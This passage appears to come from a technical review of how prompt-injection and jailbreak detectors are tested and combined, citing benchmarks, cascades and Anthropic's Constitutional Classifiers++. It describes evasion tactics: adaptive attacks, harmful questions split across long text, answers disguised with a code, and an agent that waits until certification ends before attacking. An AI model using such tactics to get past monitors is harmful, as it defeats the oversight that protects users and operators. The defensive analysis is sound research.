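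Calibration error, a common check on a detector's confidence, would not reveal the problem because it is averaged over all inputs. It measures the gap between the probabilities a detector assigns and how often attacks occur. In the service with a million requests and 100 attacks, a detector could give every attack a probability of zero and add at most 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001, to its calibration error. One of the detectors Biswas tested had a calibration error of 0.06 on all inputs, which looks good, but 0.91 on the attacks alone.

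### The same detectors on several benchmarks

Detectors are hard to compare across papers because each research group uses its own attacks and models. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, built a common platform and ran existing defences on it with their default settings. They planted instructions that fit the surrounding document, such as a phishing link or a false notice that the user's subscription has expired. Many older benchmarks use unrelated tasks, such as naming the longest river in the world.

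The table covers four detectors, including PIGuard, a trained classifier. Attack success is the share of attacks in which the model carried out the planted task, so it also depends on how often the attack works without a detector. The last row shows the quality score of the model's answers when there is no attack. A detector that wrongly blocks a document lowers this score, because the user gets no answer.

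| | No defence | DataSentinel | PromptGuard | Attention Tracker | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Open-Prompt-Injection | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, SEP | 72% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 42% | 32% | 22% | 6% | 15% |
| Attack success, PIArena, plain instructions | 56% | 26% | 30% | 0% | 27% |
| Attack success, PIArena, adapted instructions | 99% | 45% | 92% | 1% | 79% |
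| Answer quality without an attack, PIArena (out of 100) | 74 | 55 | 66 | 15 | 72 |

On the first benchmark, all four detectors appear to stop every attack. On PIArena's plain instructions, three of them let through about half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Attention Tracker still appears to stop them all, but it blocked so many harmless documents that the answers scored zero on five of the 13 tasks (last row). Geng and colleagues don't report answer quality for the detectors on the older benchmarks, so some of the zero attack success rates there may also come from a detector that blocks nearly everything.

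DataSentinel shows how an average can combine two opposite failures. On questions about short passages from the dataset SQuAD v2, it barely changed the answers but let 47% of the plain attacks succeed. When the model had to find the right passage in a long text, no attack succeeded, but answer quality without an attack fell from 100 to 8. The detector and its settings were the same in both tests, and the difference lies mostly in the length of the text.

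A detector that correctly recognises planted instructions can still miss attacks that contain none. When Geng and colleagues planted false statements instead, 81% of the attacks succeeded with no defence, and the same share succeeded with PIGuard.

### Attackers who adapt or wait

A program produced the adapted instructions in the table by revising each attack in response to the defence, which raised attack success against PromptGuard from 30% to 92%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; USENIX Security 2026), adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences.

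A test could include adaptive attackers and still not cover what they do after it ends. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, worked out how much harm an attacker can cause by waiting. An evaluator observes an agent over a series of trials and issues a certificate once there is enough evidence that harmful events are rare. The attacker does nothing until then. The evaluator sees exactly what a safe agent would show, so the certificate comes at the same point as it would for a safe agent. The attacker then begins, and the expected number of harmful events is

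v × E[(n − S₀)₊]

Here v is the probability of a harmful event in each trial under attack, n is the number of trials, and S₀ is the trial at which an unattacked agent earns its certificate. E means the average over all possible runs of the test, and the plus sign means negative values count as zero. If the certificate always comes after 20 of 100 trials and v is 0.5, the attacker can expect 40 harmful events.

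A stricter test issues the certificate later and leaves fewer of the 100 trials to attack. But operators certify an agent in order to use it afterwards. If the certificate allows H further trials that nobody inspects, the attacker can cause at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

more harmful events than would happen anyway, where p is the normal rate of such events and the evaluator certifies an unattacked agent with a probability of at least 1 − γ. With 1,000 further trials, v = 0.5, p = 0.01 and 1 − γ = 0.95, that is about 466 events. Nothing in the formula depends on how good the test is. An evaluator could reduce the number by certifying fewer safe agents, but that would defeat the purpose of the test.

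The result holds only if the attacker knows when the certificate will be issued, can leave the agent's behaviour completely unchanged until then, and keeps access afterwards. The evaluator must also never withdraw the certificate or check the agent again. Singh's theorem concerns agents, but the reasoning also applies to a detector that an operator tests once and then trusts, because an attacker can save a new method until the test is over.

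Singh checked the effect on AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks. All 48 assessments ended with a certificate. He then continued each one for four tasks with an attack and four without. The attacks caused 96 violations in 192 tasks, while the 191 completed tasks without an attack had none.

He then ran a statistical monitor during use that counted violations and permanently stopped the agent when there were too many. Although the attacker knew the rule and the current score, violations fell from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 planned tasks. Part of this drop came from the agent doing less work, as it carried out only 12.2 of the 24 tasks on average. Violations per task carried out fell from 0.50 to 0.31. The monitor also needs a reliable record of every violation, but the company with the office agent might not learn for months that its invoices had gone to a stranger.

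### What a useful test reports

A useful test measures recall at a fixed false-positive rate, with a threshold that the researchers set beforehand on separate harmless data. The F1 score is a poor substitute because it depends on how common attacks are in the test data. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 score of 0.94 if half of the test cases are attacks, and about 0.02 if one in 10,000 is.

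The fixed false-alarm rate has to be low enough for the intended use, and measuring a low rate takes many harmless cases. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent harmless cases, we can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. The service with a million requests needs a rate of one in 10,500, so a tester would have to run about 31,500 harmless cases without a false alarm to confirm it. Many of the tests described so far used a few hundred or a few thousand.

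These cases should come from real use of the kind of system the detector will protect. For the office agent, that means actual correspondence, including order numbers, forwarded threads and urgent requests from suppliers. Harmless cases that researchers choose because they resemble attacks are also informative, but their results should be reported separately because their share of the test set is arbitrary. Real traffic may contain attacks that nobody noticed, so someone has to read the flagged cases before counting them as false alarms.

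A test should include several families of attacks and report a result for each. A detector that catches every attack in four families and none in the fifth has an average recall of 80%, but an attacker who discovers the gap will use only the fifth. At least one family should come from a source not used to train the detector, and at least one attacker should know how the detector works and be able to try again. The test should also separate attempted attacks from successful ones in each family, which would have made clear what the 15.1% in the audit means.

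A test of a monitor should also report when the alarm came, as Pramod and colleagues do with the harm window. In the office, the test would record whether the alarm came before the mail program sent the invoices, and how often the same monitor interrupted an employee's ordinary work.

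## What is gained by combining the three kinds of evidence?

The company with the office agent could run a perplexity filter, a language-model judge and a monitor of the agent's actions together. Combining them helps only if they catch different attacks. The table groups the earlier results by form of attack.

| Form of attack | Statistical evidence | Semantic evidence | Temporal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
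| Gibberish string added to a harmful request | Perplexity filters caught 99% to 100% | Guards catch the request if its wording is blunt | Little need for it |
| Fluent machine-optimised string | Perplexity of the whole prompt: no better than chance | A guard that read the answers stopped most attacks | Entropy changes within the prompt: AUC of 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Fluent jailbreak written by a person | No alarm in 3,000 records | Guards caught 4% to 55% of indirect requests that the model answered | Activations drift as the model writes the answer |
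| Decomposition attack in one session | Nothing unusual expected | Little in any single message | Monitors of the whole history caught 94% to 96% |
| Planted instruction in plain prose | Nothing unusual expected | A judge caught 97% to 99% in the e-mail contest | A monitor of actions caught 99.7% |
| False passages in a document store | Groups of similar passages gave away 66% to 94% | Detectors of planted instructions caught 2% to 64% | Tracing is possible after a wrong answer |
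| Many near-identical pictures sent to a classifier | Each picture may look ordinary | No request to interpret | Stateful detectors caught 71% to 96% of requests |

These figures come from tests with different false-positive rates, so they show where evidence exists but can't be used to rank the detectors. The columns also overlap, because the monitors that catch decomposition attacks use meaning as well as order.

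If attacks leave none of the evidence a detector relies on, that detector can add only false alarms. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, 346 of the 3,000 fluent records were successful jailbreaks, and the perplexity filter let all of them through, so a second detector would have had to catch them on its own.

### When either detector flags, or both

Suppose that detector A catches 80% of attacks, detector B catches 70%, and each flags 1% of harmless cases. The operator can raise an alarm when either detector flags a case, or only when both do. If their errors are independent, the rates are

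either: recall = 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94, false-positive rate = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 2%

both: recall = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, false-positive rate = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

In the service with a million requests and 100 attacks, this gives:

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Either flags | 94 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Both flag | 56 | about 100 | 36% |

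Requiring both detectors to agree misses almost a third of the attacks that A would catch alone, but removes 99% of A's false alarms. That may suit automatic blocking, where each false alarm stops somebody's work. Acting on an alarm from either detector suits a service where one missed attack does great harm and a false alarm only triggers a further check that takes little effort.

Independence is a strong assumption. If B misses every attack that A misses, the "either" rule still catches only 80% and B adds only false alarms. The same overlap raises the "both" rule's recall from 56% to 70%. False alarms can overlap too. A company's e-mail about phishing might set off both a keyword filter and a language-model judge. If both detectors shared every false alarm, requiring agreement would leave the false-positive rate at 1%.

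Even the gain from 80% to 94% may be smaller than it looks. Lowering A's threshold until it flags 2% of harmless cases would also catch more attacks, without a second detector. The comparison is fair only if the combination and the single detector have the same false-positive rate.

### Adding up evidence from several detectors

The two rules treat a barely suspicious case and a blatant one alike. Log-likelihood ratios, which the CUSUM rule adds up over messages, can also combine the verdicts of several detectors on one case. An alarm from A contributes log(0.8/0.01) = 4.4, and its silence contributes log(0.2/0.99) = −1.6. For B, the values are 4.2 and −1.2. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the sums mean the following:

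| Who raises an alarm | Sum | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8.6 | 36% |
| Only A | 3.2 | 0.24% |
| Only B | 2.6 | 0.14% |
| Neither | −2.8 | 0.0006% |

Adding is correct only if the detectors are independent among attacks and also among harmless cases. The general formula for verdicts a and b is

log [ p(a, b | attack) / p(a, b | harmless) ] = log [ p(a | attack) / p(a | harmless) ] + log [ p(b | a, attack) / p(b | a, harmless) ]

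The last term measures how much B's verdict adds once A's is known. If B is a copy of A, the term is zero. Someone who added the two alarms would count the same evidence twice and conclude that the probability of an attack was 39% instead of 0.8%. With three detectors, two near-copies can also outvote the one with different evidence.

Dependence between two signals can also strengthen the evidence. Honest e-mails often contain instructions, and an office agent often sends documents to outsiders, so neither is alarming on its own. But if the agent is about to do exactly what a stranger's e-mail told it to, and the employee never asked for it, the match is much stronger evidence than the two scores added together. A detector can use this evidence only if it compares the e-mail with the action, which it can't do if it receives only separate scores.

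In practice, nobody knows these probabilities, so developers fit a weight for each detector to labelled examples. Detectors that nearly duplicate each other then share the weight that one of them would have received alone.

### A question beside its answer

Anthropic replaced its 2025 classifiers with a system that combines internal and semantic evidence, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). In the old system, one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer, and two kinds of attack had defeated them. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful question through a long harmless text and had the model put them together. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless when read without the question.

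These disguises can also make a model's answers less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one such attack and to 49% with another. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first, then repeatedly checks the prompt and the answer together as the answer is generated. A code that the user sets up in the prompt is therefore still visible when the classifier checks the answer. But this classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, and it increased the computation needed for the safeguards by half.

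### Paying for the expensive check only when needed

A cascade reduces this cost by running a cheap detector on everything and an expensive one only on the cases that the cheap one flags. If the two stages cost c₁ and c₂ per case, and the first passes on a share e, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of the traffic to it. On average, the cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of this, so the way to save more was to reduce that stage's compute.

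If the second stage alone decides what happens to flagged inputs, a cascade makes the same decisions as the "both" rule and misses any attack that the first stage does not flag. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, which is acceptable because its false alarms lead to a second check and not to a refusal. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* uses the same arrangement, with a guard model called on the basis of entropy changes.

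For a cheaper first stage, Cunningham and colleagues turned to a linear probe, which adds almost no computation. The probe has to judge an unfinished answer, but its training labels describe complete exchanges. A harmful answer often begins with the same polite sentences as a harmless one, and training should not teach the probe to find those sentences suspicious. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave each position t the weight

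wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σ exp(zₛ / τ), summed over all positions s

where z is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With scores of −4, −2 and 3 and a τ of 1, the last position receives 99% of the weight. Training then largely ignores the harmless opening of a harmful answer, but heavily penalises a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless one.

### Why the probe and the classifier work well together

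Cunningham and colleagues compared the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems. The training data included no exchanges from these people. They set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the chats in a public collection. The probe alone did almost as well as the larger of two separate classifiers, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with that classifier's score let through fewer attacks than using either alone. Averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers helped much less.

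The researchers explain the difference by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two detectors rank the same cases, with 1 meaning identical orders and 0 meaning unrelated ones. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's ranking correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did. All three learned from similar data, so the probe's different errors probably come from its access to the protected model's activations.

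The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the test set, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small for the best pair, because equal weights did nearly as well.

In the final system, the probe follows every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the decision depends on

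final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are log-odds, so zero means that harmful and harmless are equally likely. Suppose the system stops an answer when the final score is above zero, and the probe's score is 2. If the classifier's score is −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the classifier's score is −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system stops the answer. The classifier alone would have allowed this answer, but the final score also includes the probe's evidence.

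### What the final system achieved

The table lists the four systems in the order Anthropic developed them. A serious vulnerability is a method that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer containing at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
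| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier needs, mainly because only 5.5% of the traffic reaches the second stage. Anthropic measured this on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the system running in the background.

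At the refusal rate of 0.05%, the service with a million requests would refuse about 500 of them, compared with 3,800 at the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. If the 500 included all 100 attacks, precision would be 20%. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less often than the final one, so adding the probe did not lower refusals, although Anthropic measured the rates at different times.

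The evidence on security is weaker, because serious vulnerabilities were rare in every campaign. If the first and last systems in the table were equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable to the last one would still occur about 15% of the time. The campaigns also differed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, offered larger rewards and changed the protected model.

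Nobody in the final campaign, which took an estimated 1,736 hours, found a method that answered all eight questions in the required detail. Nor did anyone in the campaign against the cascade of two classifiers. But experts outside that campaign found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. A campaign that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

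Constitutional Classifiers++ combines what a text means with what happens inside the model, and it follows an answer token by token. It doesn't test all three kinds of evidence, because it has no separate measure of how unusual the input is. It also doesn't connect sessions or accounts.

### Extra detectors that add only false alarms

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a combination by switching its parts on and off. Their detector watches messages between agents that plan a trip. It has three components:

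- four text patterns that match well-known attack phrases;
- a behavioural check for bursts of messages, repeated probing and unusual message length;
- a language model that rates the risk of each message.

The test set contained 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, all written by another language model. The combined system raised an alarm if any component did.

| Components | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
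|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 26.0% | 10.0% | 0.382 |
| Behavioural check alone | 5.6% | 0% | 0.106 |
| Gemma 4 12B alone | 83.8% | 11.4% | 0.859 |
| All three, with Gemma 4 12B | 83.8% | 16.8% | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 8B alone | 43.4% | 2.2% | 0.596 |
| All three, with Qwen3 8B | 55.2% | 11.6% | 0.662 |

With Gemma, the other two components caught no attack that the language model had missed, and the patterns added 27 false alarms. Qwen missed many more attacks, and the other components caught 59 of them but added 47 false alarms. F1 rose because half of the test messages were attacks. In the service with a million requests, the same change would catch about 12 more of the 100 attacks and add about 94,000 false alarms.

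Adjusting Qwen's threshold worked better than adding components. Gosmar and Dahl chose a new threshold on half of the messages and tested it on the other half. Recall rose from 39.7% to 68.9%, while the false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. Much of the apparent benefit of combining detectors with Qwen therefore came from compensating for a badly set threshold.

The test was difficult for the text patterns. Many harmless messages deliberately quoted attack phrases, and the patterns caught none of the medium or difficult attacks. Requiring the patterns and Gemma to agree reduced recall to 26%, and a majority vote of the three components reached only 32%. A cascade did better. It let two of the more precise patterns raise an alarm alone and left everything else to Gemma. The results were the same as Gemma's own, but 89 of the 1,000 messages no longer needed the language model.

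That saving matters because Gemma took an average of 9.5 seconds per message on a laptop. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, the harm window of a prompt injection typically covered two messages. A slow second stage is useful against prompt injection only if the agent waits for its result before calling the tool.

The main test was a weak test of temporal evidence because nearly all its conversations consisted of one message. Gosmar and Dahl therefore ran the patterns and the behavioural check, without a language model, on 100 longer conversations, half of which were attacks. The patterns caught 23 attacks and the behavioural check caught 40. Together they caught all 50, more than the roughly 45 expected if their errors were independent. The patterns caught every attack in which the sender changed, and the behavioural check caught every burst and every series of probing questions.

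But the behavioural check also flagged all 25 harmless conversations in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question, because it counts repetitions without analysing their content. A language model might have separated these conversations from the attacks, but the experiment did not include one.

### Different methods can rely on the same clue

Two detectors can work in different ways and still make the same mistakes. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, borrowed detection methods from other fields to get independent signals for his open-source tool. One method, from forensic linguistics, compares the style of neighbouring passages to find where a second author begins. Another, from genetics, aligns a text with known attack phrases even when synonyms replace some words or extra words are inserted, much as geneticists align related sequences despite mutations.

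Munirathinam first tested both new methods on 80 artificial documents, 30 of which contained planted instructions. His existing text patterns caught 24 of the 30. Adding either new method caught the other six, so adding both brought no further gain. Both detected the same feature, commands in capital letters that stood out from calm business prose.

He then tested 50 new documents in which the planted instructions matched the tone of the surrounding text. The style detector, which had an F1 score of 1.000 on the artificial documents, scored 0.000 on these. The combined tool still caught 22 of 30 attacks and flagged 2 of 20 harmless documents, for an F1 score of 0.815. Munirathinam takes this as support for combining detectors, because the others made up for the one that failed.

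This result supports combining the evidence less strongly than it seems to. The style detector caught no attacks and flagged two harmless documents, as many as the whole tool did. Without it, the tool would probably have caught the same 22 attacks with fewer false alarms. The test shows that using several detectors can help when an operator can't always tell in advance which one will work, but it doesn't show that their combined signals detect attacks better than one working detector.

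A small experiment with adaptive attacks has a similar limit. Twenty attacks were shortened to evade the style detector, and all of them did, but the complete tool caught every one. With its trained classifier switched off, it still caught 14. However, the attacks targeted only the style detector, and an attacker who knew about the whole tool would try to evade all its parts at once. Munirathinam tested his own tool on small samples and has not yet run the full version of this experiment.

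### Using repeated alarms

Some attackers reveal themselves by failing several times before they succeed. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied this in an online game where players try to make a language model reveal a password. Players need the password to reach the next level, so success is easy to verify. The researchers collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players.

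One study compared three defences: a search for forbidden words, a language model that checks the exchange, and detailed instructions to the protected model. Each defence was tested on the final prompts from a game, and only 14.5% of these attacks were blocked by every defence. Each defence also stopped some attacks that the other two let through, so combining them raised security.

Three yes-or-no verdicts can be combined into one decision in 256 ways, few enough to try every one. Pfister and colleagues tested them all for different balances between stopping attacks and serving honest users. For some of these balances, the best rule was less strict than blocking on any alarm but stricter than blocking only when all defences agreed. An operator might, for example, block a request when one particular defence raises an alarm, or when the other two both do.

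The researchers then added temporal evidence by ending a session after three blocked prompts. This stopped 75% of the attacks that had passed all three defences, because the players had already had at least three prompts blocked before one succeeded. Munirathinam's tool similarly lowers the threshold for a source after several scores just below it. He checked that this works as designed but did not measure how many real attacks it catches.

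Such a rule can also catch honest users. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of prompts and its errors are independent, a harmless session of 20 prompts has a 0.1% chance of reaching three alarms. If it wrongly flags 10%, the chance is 32%. Real errors cluster because a person who writes training material about fraud, for example, may trigger the detector with every other question. Pfister and colleagues assembled their harmless sessions from independently drawn prompts, so they could not measure this effect.

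Requiring repeated evidence can also reduce false alarms. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) has a language model judge behaviour in each round and looks for consistent evidence before it reports an adversary. A threshold of three rounds gave the best balance between correct and missed detections. The password game, by contrast, blocked every suspicious prompt at once and added a penalty at the third alarm. Waiting for three alarms is safe only if the first two rounds can do little harm, which is not true when a single message can make an agent send the invoices.

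### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have removed statistical, semantic and temporal detection in turn from one system and measured the effect on the same attacks. Yu and colleagues came closest with their fraud-detection framework, removing five groups of features one at a time and testing the results on simulated attacks. But these groups don't match the three kinds of evidence. The group for the current prompt, for example, includes both the prompt's length, which is statistical, and suspicious keywords, which are a crude sign of meaning.

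*AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against planted instructions, tests temporal evidence more narrowly. The complete system stopped all 949 attacks on each model it protected. When the researchers switched off the part that follows trends over several steps, 1.96% of attacks succeeded on one group of office tasks. Removing the part that cleans suspicious material weakened the defence far more, so temporal evidence added little to a system that stopped nearly all attacks without it.

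A direct test would compare seven systems at the same overall false-positive rate, running each kind of detection alone, each pair, and all three together. It would also need separate results for each form of attack, because perplexity would look indispensable on a test set full of gibberish strings and useless on one made up of fluent e-mails.
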